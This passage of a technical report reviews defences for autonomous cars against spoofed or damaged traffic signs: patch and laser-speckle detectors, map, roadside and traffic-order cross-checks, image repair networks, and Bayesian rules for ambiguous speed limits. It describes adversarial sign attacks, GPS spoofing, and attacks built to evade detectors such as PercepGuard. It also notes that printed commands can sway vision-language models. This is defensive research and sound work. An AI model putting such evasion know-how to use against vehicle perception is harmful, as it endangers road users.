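The car also keeps moving while it collects frames. Ten frames at 30 frames per second take a third of a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 4.5 metres. In ADAV's half-second interval, it travels about 6.7 metres. This distance matters less if the car begins checking when the sign first becomes readable.

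### Size, height, depth and surroundings

A car that knows how far it has driven can measure a sign with one camera. Suppose the sign is *w*₁ pixels wide in one image and *w*₂ pixels wide after the car has driven a distance *s* towards it. If the sign is standing still, its distance in the first image was

*d* = *s* × *w*₂ / (*w*₂ − *w*₁),

and its real width is *w*₁ × *d* / *f*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign that grows from 30 to 50 pixels over 20 metres was 50 metres away and is 0.75 metres wide. If its centre was 24 pixels above the level of the camera in the first image, it is 0.6 metres higher than the camera. With the camera 1.4 metres above the road, the sign is at 2 metres, which *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* gives as the typical height for traffic signs.

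The car can then flag a "sign" that is too large, too low or moving. Ma and colleagues note that someone could put their disguised fakes on a billboard, a pedestrian's clothes or the back of a vehicle. A picture on a lorry travelling ahead at the car's own speed would not grow in the images, so it could not be a fixed sign. The check would also flag a real stop sign carried on a road crew's lorry. The thresholds have to be generous, because measuring the first width as 31 pixels instead of 30 changes the calculated size by about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the method needs testing on real signs.

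Lidar can check depth directly. A sign projected onto a wall or a tree has no metal plate, so the laser measures the wall or tree instead. The closest speed figure comes from a check on vehicles. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports a 98% success rate and 91% recall in detecting fake cars in lidar data, at 41 checks per second. It leaves smaller objects to future research, so these figures may not hold for signs.

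Infrared light can reveal one type of attack. Some cars use cameras without infrared filters to see better at night, and these cameras record an infrared laser spot on a sign even though people cannot see the spot. When Sato and colleagues drove a camera towards such signs at 5 to 13 km/h, the software misread them in at least 80% of frames, so a check for sudden changes in the software's reading of a sign would find few.

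Their detector instead uses the laser's appearance. Laser light reflected from a rough surface forms speckle, a random grain of bright and dark dots, and the camera shows it in a false colour such as purple, magenta or orange. The software crops the sign, selects areas in the expected colours, and filters out smooth areas, leaving only fine grain. It flags the sign if more than 1% of the selected region has this grain.

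On 75 attacked and 75 clean daytime images, it detected 96% of the attacks with a 2.7% false alarm rate. At night, with the same number of each, it detected 92% with a 6.7% false alarm rate. The paper's introduction pairs the 96% daytime detection rate with the 6.7% night-time false alarm rate.

The samples are small. The daytime false alarm rate comes from two false alarms in 75 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 9%. All the images came from the team's own outdoor tests with one camera model, and engineers would have to measure the false colours again for another camera. Sato and colleagues present the detector as a proof of concept and give no running time. An infrared filter on the lens would block the attack completely, but the camera would lose some night vision.

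Software can also check whether an object fits its surroundings. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained one network per type of object to learn what normally appears around it, and flagged objects that did not fit. They report a ROC-AUC above 0.95 in most cases, where ROC-AUC is the probability that an attacked example gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not give the false alarm rate at a given threshold. The method depends on one design of object detector. A more general version, *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021), turns the list of detected objects into a sentence and uses a language model to check whether they belong together. Its ROC-AUC was above 0.72 in most cases.

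Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) combine several of these cues in *PhySense*, which uses each object's texture, movement and interactions with other objects, such as vehicles slowing down at a stop sign. They report that it detected and corrected over 99% of misclassified objects in two driving data sets and a simulator. They also tested it on the road with a Tesla Model 3, but the targets were an SUV and smaller vehicles, not signs. Their first implementation was too slow, so they split the work into parallel tasks. The project page reports that the car's path with the system running differed by less than 3 centimetres on average from its path without it.

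| Detector | Raises an alarm when | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser speckle (Sato and colleagues) | Over 1% of the selected region has laser-like grain | 300 images of signs | 96% detected, 2.7% false alarms by day; 92% and 6.7% by night |
| PercepGuard (Man and colleagues) | Movement does not suit the object's class | Displayed and projected patches | 96% detected |
| PhySense (Yu and colleagues) | Texture, movement and interactions contradict the label | Driving data, simulator | Over 99% detected and corrected |
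| Lidar consistency | A detected car does not move as expected | Fake cars in lidar data | 98% success rate, 41 checks per second |
| Context (Li and colleagues) | An object does not fit its surroundings | General photographs | ROC-AUC above 0.95 in most cases |

The first row is the only one that measures both rates on traffic signs, and it covers a single kind of attack.

### Where the detectors fail

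An attacker who knows the detector can design an attack to evade it. PercepGuard's detection rate fell to 2.8% against *FlyTrap*, an attack built to keep the target's movement plausible. That is below its 5.0% false alarm rate, so an alarm was no longer evidence of an attack. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes because the attack shifted the boxes around objects only slightly. *ADC* (2021) presents attacks designed to evade context checks as well. Yu and colleagues found that PhySense made attacks harder even when the attacker knew about it, but they call it "not bulletproof".

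Attacks can also change in ways a detector's designers did not anticipate. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a vehicle that looks different from each angle, so the vehicle's apparent position shifts smoothly as the observing car moves. The frames are consistent with one another, but the error still causes unnecessary braking. The infrared display that Kühr and colleagues tested on sign classifiers does not need a high-power laser, and the attacker can switch it on or change its pattern. If its light produces no speckle, the speckle detector would probably miss it.

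A detector can also raise a false alarm on a genuine sign that is damaged. It may flag a stop sign with a band sticker because the sticker is a patch, or an old sign with peeling film because it differs from the training images. The flag is a false alarm if the car reads the sign correctly, but it is useful if the car misreads the sign, even though nobody attacked it. Tests that use only clean signs as the genuine examples therefore understate the false alarm rate on real roads. Because attacks are rare, most alarms will be for genuine signs even if that rate is low.

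Running more detectors does not necessarily help. Five independent detectors with a 3% false alarm rate each would flag about 14% of genuine signs if any one could raise the alarm. Requiring two to agree would reduce this to under 1%, but an attack that only one detector can recognise would then get through. Mud on a sign might also set off several detectors at once, so the real false alarm rate with two required would be higher than calculated.

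Image checks cannot reliably catch a counterfeit made to the official design. If someone puts up a standard stop sign at the standard height beside a junction that should not have one, the classifier correctly labels it a stop sign. The score is high, several models give the same label, the label is consistent across frames, and lidar detects a metal plate. A certified defence could correctly certify the label. Context checks might flag a stop sign in the middle of a motorway, but one at a junction looks normal. The same applies to a genuine sign that someone has moved from another street or that a road crew has left behind. To tell whether the sign belongs there, the car needs information from a source other than the sign.

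## Checking a sign against maps, road authorities and other vehicles

A car can check whether a sign belongs where it stands against its stored map, radio messages from the roadside, road authorities' published data, other cars' reports or the behaviour of nearby traffic. Any of these can be wrong or missing, most often just after the road has changed.

### Stored maps

A detailed map can list each sign's type and position. To check a sign, the car works out its own position, looks up which signs it should be able to see, and compares them with what the camera detects. The map may lack a sign that the camera detects, or list a different type in the same place. It may also list a sign that the camera has not detected, and no check of the image alone can reveal that mismatch.

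Maps go out of date, though not often on any given road. Lambert and Hays (*Trust, but Verify*, 2022) searched thousands of hours of driving, recorded by a self-driving fleet over more than nine months, for places where the road no longer matched the map. Real changes were so rare that they trained their detection software largely on artificially altered maps. A map that is accurate almost everywhere can therefore still be wrong at most roadworks.

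The comparison also fails if the car is wrong about its own position. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) treats errors of a few metres as typical when ordinary car sensors locate a sign, even without interference. A few metres can separate a motorway lane from a slip road with its own speed limit.

An attacker can make the positioning error much larger by sending false satellite signals that gradually shift a vehicle's apparent position. In *Multimodal In-Vehicle Sensor Fusion for Cyber-Secured Autonomous Navigation*, Rahman, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) showed through field experiments that this can mislead a vehicle without triggering the usual alarms. A car that places itself one street away would compare a genuine no-entry sign with the wrong street's records and might conclude that the sign was fake.

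Their defence predicts the car's movement from its speedometer, accelerometer and gyroscope, and raises an alarm if the satellite position moves differently. It detected false positions with 97.3% accuracy. Where the team had deliberately degraded the satellite signal, a backup method that recognises junctions as landmarks cut position errors by 85% compared with satellite positioning alone. The team did not measure how many sign checks would have gone wrong.

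### Messages from the roadside

Some junctions have roadside units, which are radio transmitters that send data to passing vehicles. Utah's transport department (Utah DOT, 2026) says a connected junction broadcasts traffic light timing, the junction's layout, and corrections that help vehicles calculate their position. The corrections would make a map check more reliable. The layout would help a vehicle check a doubtful turn ban only if it included the ban.

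Signs could also provide machine-readable information. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of attacks using printed advertisements, suggests that future signs could transmit their rules by radio. *MobilBye* (2019), an earlier study of spoofed signs, proposes a printed code containing the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but any car can check it. If someone copied the code onto a sign elsewhere, its coordinates would not match the car's position, although false satellite signals could hide the mismatch.

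*bAdvertisement* would have cars ignore any sign without a code. That would be dangerous until every genuine sign had one, including the temporary signs that road crews put out.

A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the rule still applies. If a crew leaves a transmitter on after roadworks, it will keep broadcasting a correctly signed but outdated closure. Attackers may also send false messages to influence a car's route, as a later section explains.

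V2X equipment is scarce where sign checks need it most, because the programmes concentrate on junctions with traffic lights and a doubtful stop sign usually stands at a junction without them. Georgia has the equipment at more than 1,200 junctions with traffic lights, according to METRO Magazine. That is under 0.4% of the 330,000 such junctions that Verizon's *V2X the opportunity is now* estimates for the United States, though the national share is higher because other states have equipment too. In September 2026 the U.S. DOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* was still describing demonstrations, although these included vehicles with equipment from the carmakers.

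The European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026) counts about 5,900 roadside units, 3,900 of them on the trans-European network of main roads. Connected services cover 32,700 km of that network, including 12,000 km where they reach cars only through mobile phone networks. Some countries concluded that their services no longer met the EU's legal definition because the messages were not "secured and trusted". An unauthenticated message is a weak check on a suspicious sign, since someone could have faked both.

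Austria, the Czech Republic and Germany have also put transmitters on many warning trailers and on maintenance or emergency vehicles. This may be the most useful arrangement for checking temporary signs, because the transmitter arrives with the roadworks.

### Traffic orders and roadworks data

Road authorities usually know about a closure before any car detects the sign, but cars can get this information from them only in some countries.

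In the United States, 35 states publish roadworks data in a standard format, according to the Federal Highway Administration fact sheet *Connected Corridors*. The U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026) counts 40 active feeds as of June. The feeds go to mapping and navigation companies, among others. They cover roadworks, so they cannot confirm an ordinary stop sign.

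A state's feed may omit some of its roadworks. The Volpe Center monitors the feeds for errors, but checking for faulty records would probably not reveal a closure that nobody reported. One respondent in the *CWZ VV Survey Results Summary* (2025) from ITE, a professional body for transport engineers, said that keeping the data fresh depends mainly on contractors telling the traffic management centre. Connected devices helped at only a limited number of sites. If a crew closes a lane an hour early and doesn't call, a car will see a closure sign that the feed contradicts.

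In England, the legal document behind a speed limit or one-way street is a traffic regulation order, usually on paper. The Department for Transport's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) describes a central collection of digital versions that anyone can use for free. Each is an extract from the order and has no legal force. The department's technical guide, *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, lists automated vehicles among the intended uses and warns that its data model may be incomplete or contain errors.

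Publication is not yet compulsory, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government require it through further regulations. *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* (2026), by AppyWay, which sells software for publishing these orders, reported on 29 September that the regulations had not yet gone to Parliament. Councils would then have about 12 weeks to comply.

The government is giving each English highway authority £37,000 towards the cost, about £5.9 million in total, which implies roughly 160 authorities. Causeway, another supplier, says only 32 took part in the first trial, which processed over 5,000 orders. AppyWay says the coming duty will apply to new orders, so an old one-way street could be missing from the data until its council digitises the record.

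Temporary rules should benefit most from digital traffic regulation orders (TROs). TransportXtra's *Digital TROs will make data freely available to drivers, says DfT* reports that, according to the department, temporary speed limits and road closures had not been updated automatically.

The European Commission found "uneven and sometimes limited availability" of data on traffic rules across the EU. Closure data was better, with most countries reporting broad availability on the main trans-European roads. A few had none, although the deadline for the most important of those roads was 31 December 2025. A separate warning service, which covers hazards such as short-term roadworks and blocked roads, reached over 90% of the main network in 17 countries. Three countries reported less than 30%, and seven reported no coverage. These figures describe main roads, so a driverless taxi on city streets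 would get less help than they suggest.

### Other cars and surrounding traffic

A company with many cars can check a sign against what its other cars detected. In the system that Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues describe, which Renault helped to develop, each car compares the signs it detects with its map. If they differ, the car uploads its observations to a server. The server then requests observations from every car that enters the area and groups the reported signs by type and location. It sends out a corrected map only when the combined data is good enough.

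One misreading therefore does not immediately change everyone's map, but real changes also take longer to appear. On a street that two fleet cars use each day, a three-day closure might end before the server confirms it. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update (2024)*, a survey, also describes systems in which a car judges a change during a single drive and may pass it directly to other vehicles. This is faster, but a false sign could spread just as quickly.

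Several reports are much stronger evidence than one if their errors are independent. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues simulated fleets of 5 to 50 vehicles whose cameras miss 10% of signs and identify a sign's type correctly 95% of the time. At those error rates, one car would detect a sign and identify it correctly 85.5% of the time, and at least three of five cars would do so about 97.6% of the time. One car missing a mapped sign would be weak evidence that somebody had removed it, but three cars in a row would miss a sign that was still there only once in a thousand times.

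However, the simulation draws each recognition error at random, while real cars of the same model share software. Five such cars could all misread a sign in the same way, so five matching reports would be little stronger evidence than one. Reports from cars with different cameras and software would be better evidence, though snow on a sign could still prevent all of them from reading it correctly.

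The car can also check a sign against the behaviour of nearby drivers, which needs no data connection but does require other traffic. If vehicles are coming out of a street towards the car, a no-entry sign at the entrance is more likely to be genuine. If cars from every direction stop at a junction, a stop sign there is probably genuine too. PhySense already uses cues of this sort. Traffic is a poor guide to speed limits, because many drivers exceed them. A lorry driving past a closure sign doesn't prove the sign is fake either, because the lorry may belong to the road crew.

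### How much a contradiction proves

The following numbers are illustrative. They show how much a second source can add to a detector that examines the sign itself.

Suppose that one sign in 10,000 is spoofed, and that the detector flags 96% of spoofed signs and 1% of genuine ones. Among a million signs, 100 are spoofed and the detector flags 96 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine signs. The chance that a flagged sign is spoofed is

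96 / (96 + 9,999) ≈ 0.95%, or about 1%.

Now suppose that the map contradicts 95% of spoofed signs and 2% of genuine ones, and that these rates are the same for flagged signs as for all others. About 91 of the spoofed signs and 200 of the genuine ones are then both flagged and contradicted, so the chance of spoofing rises to

91 / (91 + 200) ≈ 31%.

The map is even more useful for clearing false alarms. It matches about 9,800 of the 9,999 genuine signs that the detector flagged. If a flagged sign matches the map, the chance that it is spoofed falls to about 1 in 2,000, and the car can usually carry on. The map alone would be a poor detector, because it would conflict with about 20,000 genuine signs and only 95 spoofed ones.

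The 31% depends on the detector and the map making unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful at roadworks. A temporary sign may trigger the detector because it is dirty, tilted or mounted on an unusual frame, and it is also likely to be missing from the map. The map might therefore contradict far more than 2% of the genuine signs that the detector flags.

| Flagged genuine signs that the map contradicts | Number per million signs | Chance that a flagged and contradicted sign is spoofed |
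|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 31% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |

At 50%, the contradiction adds almost nothing to the detector's original alarm.

The map can also wrongly match a spoofed sign. If a fake stands for a week and the fleet's cars report it, the server may add it to the map. Later cars would then check the sign against their own fleet's mistake. If this happened to half of the 96 flagged spoofed signs, 48 would appear confirmed. A map update based only on camera reports should therefore not count as an independent check of the same sign.

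A road authority's data can restore some of the lost certainty. Suppose a feed lists 80% of the genuine rules that the map lacks and none of the spoofed ones. In the 20% row, it would explain 1,600 of the 2,000 genuine contradictions, and the chance that an unexplained contradiction comes from a spoofed sign would rise from 4% to about 19%. In the 2% row, that chance would rise from 31% to about 70%. Given the current state of the data, 80% looks optimistic outside well-covered main roads.

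### When the map and the sign disagree

A map shows the road as of its last update. Road crews put up temporary signs when the road changes, so a genuine closure sign will often contradict the map. A car that always trusts the map will ignore fake closure signs, but it will also drive into real closures. Driverless cars have passed real closure signs, as the later section on Waymo describes, though trusting the map is only one possible reason.

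A car could instead always follow the sign it sees, or follow whichever rule is stricter. The table compares these policies in five situations. In the table, "follow the sign" means relying on the camera, even when it detects no sign.

| Situation | Follow the map | Follow the sign | Follow the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake 80 km/h sign on a 30 km/h street | Correct speed | Far too fast | Correct speed |
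| Fake no-entry sign on an open street | Correct route | Needless detour | Needless detour |
| Real closure that the map lacks | Enters the closure | Correct route | Correct route |
| Mapped stop sign behind branches | Stops correctly | Fails to stop | Stops correctly |
| Limit raised from 30 to 50 km/h, map out of date | Too slow | Correct speed | Too slow |

Following the stricter rule avoids the most dangerous mistakes in the table but causes delays. This policy can also be dangerous, for example when a car obeys a false 30 km/h limit on a motorway. Sometimes neither rule is stricter, for instance when the sign and the map show a one-way street running in opposite directions. Anyone with a convincing no-entry sign could also close a street to every car that follows the policy.

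Even so, the earlier probabilities favour caution about closures. A flagged closure sign that contradicts the map has a 31% chance of not being genuine, so it is still genuine more than two times out of three. Ignoring it makes sense only if a needless detour is more than about 2.2 times as bad as entering a road that really is closed. That seems unlikely on an ordinary trip, since a closed road may contain workers or an open trench.

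A workable compromise is to let the map add a restriction but not cancel one. If the map lists a stop sign that the camera cannot see, the car stops. If the camera detects a closure that the map lacks, the car stays out until a more current source shows that the road is open, such as an authenticated message from the road authority. The lack of a reported closure in a feed would not be enough, because contractors don't report every closure. Speed limits on fast roads need an exception that gives some weight to the road type and the speed of other traffic.

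Carmakers say little publicly about how their cars settle these conflicts. The Renault system specifies what evidence is needed to change the shared map, but each car still needs a rule for the period before the update arrives. The EU's test for speed assistance scores the speed limit the car displays, regardless of its source, so it appears to let manufacturers choose which source to use.

In the Belgian test, Tesla's system recognised 30 km/h signs but often displayed 50. The map may have overridden the camera, or the system may have misjudged where the limit ended, but it is unclear from the published account which happened.

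## Reconstructing or inferring what a sign should say

When a car has nothing to check a doubtful sign against, or the map and the road authority's data are out of date, it can still try to work out what the sign should say. It can repair the camera image of the sign and read it again, or infer the rule from the sign's shape, the road markings and the rest of the scene. Both methods give the most likely rule, which may be wrong, so the result is much safer as a reason to slow down than as a reason to speed up.

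### Repairing the image

The simplest repairs filter the whole image. Compressing it, or cropping and resizing it at random, can disrupt a faint pattern that an attacker has tuned to individual pixels. Khan, Chowdhury and Khan (2022), in *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers*, combined random cropping and resizing with a vote among classifiers and software that reads the text on a sign. The combination classified American signs with 99% accuracy without an attack and 88% on average under four kinds of attack. All four altered the digital image rather than the sign, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would handle a large sticker.

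Later work mostly uses neural networks to rebuild the image of the sign. One such network, an autoencoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list. When trained on pairs of tampered and clean signs, it learns to output the clean version.

Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025), in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, tested image repair on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of about 50,000 images of 43 types of sign. Small changes across the whole image cut their classifier's accuracy from 98.8% to as little as 25.5%. Repairing the images before classifying them raised accuracy by at most about 10%, or about 30% against a stronger attack that makes the changes in several steps. The team calls the 10% gain inadequate for autonomous vehicles.

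Martinović and colleagues also used autoencoders to detect tampering. The most sensitive version caught between 72% and 100% of attacks, depending on their strength, but it also flagged about 70% of clean signs. They accept this because a false alarm would only trigger a cautious response, such as human intervention or rerouting. That seems to understate the disruption. A car that passed ten genuine signs would respond this way to about seven of them, and it would hardly ever finish a trip on its planned route.

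Another approach uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *Detection of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* (Villarini, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues, 2023) first uses an autoencoder to flag abnormal signs, then a GAN to produce a clean version. The autoencoder was right 84% of the time on real data sets. Across several kinds of attack that the team designed, the repair raised the recognition software's average F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong identifications and has a maximum of 1, from 0.41 to 0.641. That is still too low for a car to rely on.

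That study and the one by Khan and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest. Chowdhury has since worked on a successor, which Enan and Chowdhury (2025) describe in *GAN-Based Single-Stage Defense for Traffic Sign Classification Under Adversarial Patch Attack*. Their GAN needs no advance knowledge of what a sticker looks like. They report that it improved accuracy under attack by up to 80.8%, and by 58% across all the signs they considered. Neither figure can be compared directly with an F1 score.

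A car can use the correct label for a sign without a repaired image of it. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) tries to estimate the label an image had before the attack by altering the image until the classifier's answer changes. Tampered images tend to lie close to the boundary between two labels, so a small change is often enough. The method assumes that every input has been attacked, so a genuine sign that a detector wrongly flagged would probably get the wrong label.

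### One repair, step by step

*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents SafeSign, a system for repairing signs that attackers have altered with light. The system illustrates most of the steps in a repair.

1. **Find the sign.** A detector locates the sign in the camera image, and the software crops it out and scales it to 64 × 64 pixels.
2. **Find the damage.** Many defences search for the suspicious area and blank it out. SafeSign skips this step. Its training images contain artificial damage in many different places, so the network learns to correct the image wherever the damage is.
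3. **Fill it in.** The network takes several images, extracts the features of each, and learns how much weight to give to each colour channel and each image. It combines them into one repaired picture. Accuracy levelled off at about 95% once the number of images passed six.
4. **Classify the result.** The car's existing recognition software reads the repaired picture, with no retraining.

Skipping the second step avoids the risk of erasing the wrong area, which can do more harm than the attack. Ma and colleagues tested several patch-detection tools against their fake signs. One, NutNet, gave some protection, but with it running, the recognition software detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another, NAPGuard, kept detection of genuine signs at 97% but appeared to give the least protection.

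Cao and colleagues tested SafeSign on German, Chinese and Persian sign collections with three recognition models. They simulated infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected graffiti, with 3,000 images of each. Average accuracy on the repaired signs was 94.7%, an improvement of 54.8%. Accuracy without the repair was therefore about 40% if the improvement is in percentage points, or about 61% if it is relative. Running signs that had not been tampered with through the repair changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, which matters because most signs a car passes are undamaged.

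SafeSign's results may not carry over to a real road. Cao and colleagues chose the images it combines at random from images of the same type of sign, rather than using successive views of one sign. A part damaged in one image is therefore probably intact in another. If a car approached a single sign with a laser spot on the 3, the spot would be on the 3 in all six images.

The way Cao and colleagues trained the network is also a reason for caution. They adjusted it until the classifier labeled the repaired picture correctly, which doesn't require the picture to match the original sign. The network may therefore work more like a second classifier that outputs an image.

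Combining several images of a sign can restore missing information if the images are not all missing the same part. If a branch hides a digit from 40 metres away but not from 25, the car can copy the digit from the later image, and the result is evidence about the sign. If every image lacks the digit, the reconstruction network has to supply it from what it learned in training.

### A lost digit stays lost

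*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much sign recognition depends on the middle of the sign. It examines PatchCleanser, which covers parts of a sign with masks and checks whether the label stays the same. On German signs, the error rate was about 3% with a mask near the edge and between 50% and 59% with a mask over the centre, which hid about 8% of the image. PatchCleanser could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit images, because with the digits hidden, "30, 50 and 80 look the same".

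Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on images with the same masks applied. The share of signs that PatchCleanser could certify rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, and accuracy on signs with digital patches rose from 74.6% to 85.7%. This is probably a better approach than repainting, since the classifier learns to use whatever traces of the sign remain. However, the tests used only digital patches covering 2.4% of the image, and the attack targeted the classifier without its defence. The team gives no separate figure after retraining for speed-limit signs, which provide the classifier with the least information.

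Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, can now generate very convincing signs. In *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) blanked out 5,182 signs in street photographs, most of them speed limits, and had eight models fill them back in. Text-reading software then checked whether the digits were exactly right. The table leaves out one model, which scored 0.8%.

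| Model | Did the prompt include the limit? | Digits exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| MAT | No | 0.0% |
| LaMa | No | 0.2% |
| BrushNet | Yes | 13.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 20.7% |
| PowerPaint | Yes | 23.2% |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Yes | 44.2% |
| The team's own model | Yes | 91.1% |

The first two models mostly painted the background over the sign. The others had the correct limit in their instructions, so the 91.1% measures how well the model follows an instruction, and a car that already knew the limit would not need the picture.

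Li and colleagues also changed the number in the instruction, and the model produced a different speed limit in the same place, with the same lighting and viewing angle. It can generate a clean 30 or a clean 80 from the same damaged sign, so a clean result is not evidence of the original limit.

The model was built to produce training data, where its developers consider an image with a wrong digit worse than no image. It would also be too slow for a moving car. Each image took 8.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 120 metres.

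Repairing an image can also make a fake sign more convincing. A network trained to turn anything sign-like into a clean sign has no output that means "this is not a sign". The street-art pictures that Ma and colleagues designed to pass for a 5 km/h limit might come out as a clean 5 km/h sign, without the odd texture that a detector could have flagged. SafeSign's tests all began with genuine signs, so they don't show how often this would happen. A car that repairs images should therefore run its tampering checks on the original image and keep the sign marked as untrusted after the repair.

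### Inferring the rule from the scene

When a sign's face is damaged or hidden, the rest of the scene is often easier to trust, because tampering or an overgrown hedge usually affects only the sign. A car can also often recognise a stop sign by its octagonal shape, or a yield sign by its downward-pointing triangle, even under snow or graffiti. Shape helps much less with the signs that affect a route, because in most of Europe speed limits, turn bans and weight limits are all round with a red border.

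A car can also use the backs of signs that face other traffic. Suppose a branch hides the stop sign at a crossroads, but the car can see the back of an octagonal sign facing oncoming traffic. Stop signs on opposite approaches usually come in pairs, so the car probably has to stop too. Signs on a one-way street face the traffic, so a car about to enter from the wrong end sees mostly their backs, and often a row of parked cars pointing towards it. This would be good evidence that a rusted red disc at the entrance is a no-entry sign.

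Road markings and junction layout add weaker clues. A solid line across the lane suggests a stop sign, although traffic lights and level crossings have such lines too. Snow that covers a sign has usually covered the line as well. Traffic on a narrow side street probably has to give way where it meets a wide road.

When there is no speed sign, the car should assume the default legal limit. In Germany, for example, this is 50 km/h in towns and 100 km/h on ordinary roads outside them. But the default is a poor guess at what a damaged or unreadable sign says, because speed signs are often put up where the default does not apply.

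Earlier signs can help the car infer what a damaged sign should say. Speed limits before roadworks usually come down in steps, so after a 100 and an 80, a damaged sign is more likely to be a 60 than a 120. This inference fails if the car missed one of the earlier signs or if the roadworks end there.

A vision-language model could use the octagon across the junction, the worn line and the waiting cars together to infer that the car should stop. Martinović and colleagues suggest combining such models with image repair in future work. The answer would still be a guess based on what is typical, and tests by Burbano and colleagues showed that a printed command in view can change such a model's output.

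None of the repair studies above measured how often clues from the scene lead to the right rule. Researchers could test this fairly simply by blanking out signs in recorded drives, having the software infer the rule, and comparing its answers with the real signs, separately for speed limits, stop signs and route signs. Without such results, it is hard to say how much weight a car should give to a clue such as the octagonal back of a sign.

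### A sign that could be 30 or 80

For example, a car driving at 50 km/h near the edge of a town might come to a round sign with a red border. The 0 is clear, but paint covers the left half of the first digit. The right halves of a 3 and an 8 look nearly the same, so the limit could be 30 or 80. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the car has seen the image are

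odds of 80 to 30 = (odds before the image) × P(image | 80) / P(image | 30).

If the paint hides everything that distinguishes the two digits, the image is equally likely in both cases, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The repaired picture can't change them either, because the software computes it from the damaged one.

The repair does add information about the mix of signs in its training data. If that mix contained three 80 signs for every 30 sign, the network's best guess is 80, so it draws a clean 80. But if 30 signs are four times as common as 80 signs on roads like this one, that guess is wrong four times out of five. The classifier may still give the picture a score of 0.99, because the score measures how much the picture looks like an 80.

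The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. If the limit is 80 km/h and the car drives at 30, it loses 75 seconds per kilometre and may annoy the drivers behind it. If the limit is 30 km/h and the car drives at 80, it has about seven times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², it needs about 46 metres to stop instead of 9.

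Let *R* be how many times worse it is to drive at 80 in a 30 zone than to drive at 30 in an 80 zone. Choosing 80 is then worthwhile only if

P(80) > *R* / (1 + *R*).

With *R* = 20, the car needs to be more than 95% sure that the limit is 80 to choose 80, and with *R* = 100, more than 99% sure. A chance of about 5% or 1%, respectively, that the limit is 30 is enough for it to choose 30. The repaired sign has only a 20% chance of being an 80, which is far too low to choose 80 in either case, so the car should choose 30.

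Corroborating evidence can make it safe enough for the car to speed up. Suppose that the map lists 80 for 95% of the roads where the limit is 80, and for 2% of the roads where it is 30. If the map lists 80 here, the odds that the limit is 80 rise from 1:4 to about 12:1, a chance of 92%. That is still too low for the car to speed up, even with *R* = 20. If the car then passes a second, undamaged sign and reads it as 80, and such a reading is 90 times as likely at an 80 sign as at a 30 sign, the chance rises to 99.9%, and the car can speed up.

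As with the earlier map checks, these figures assume that the sources make unrelated mistakes, so a map entry based on other cars' repaired images of this sign would not count as a second source.

### Tightening and relaxing a rule

The calculation suggests that, in general, a car may tighten the rule it is following based on a reconstruction alone, but may relax the rule only if a source that does not depend on the same image corroborates the reconstruction. This extends the compromise on maps, under which a map may add a restriction but not cancel one.

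| Damaged sign | Reconstruction | Effect | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, driving at 50 | 30 | Tightens | Slows to 30 |
| Speed limit, driving at 50 | 80, but 30 is possible | Relaxes | Slows to 30 until another source confirms 80 |
| Octagon covered in snow | Stop | Tightens | Stops |
| Stop sign with stickers | Speed limit | Relaxes | Stops |
| Rusted red disc at a side street | No entry | Tightens | Stays out |
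| Closure sign with a torn face | Road open | Relaxes | Stays out until another source confirms it |

The second row shows that ignoring a reconstruction that relaxes the rule is not enough. If the car stayed at 50, it would still be going 20 km/h too fast in a 30 zone. It should consider every reading that the undamaged parts of the sign allow and choose a manoeuvre that is legal under all of them. If the sign could read 30 or 80, any speed up to 30 km/h meets this condition.

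This only works if the list of plausible readings is sensible. On a motorway with three lanes and a central barrier, a 30 limit is so unlikely that the car may remove it from the list. Doing so relaxes the rule, so the car needs evidence other than the sign itself. The lanes, the barrier and the speed of the surrounding traffic would usually be enough, except at motorway roadworks.

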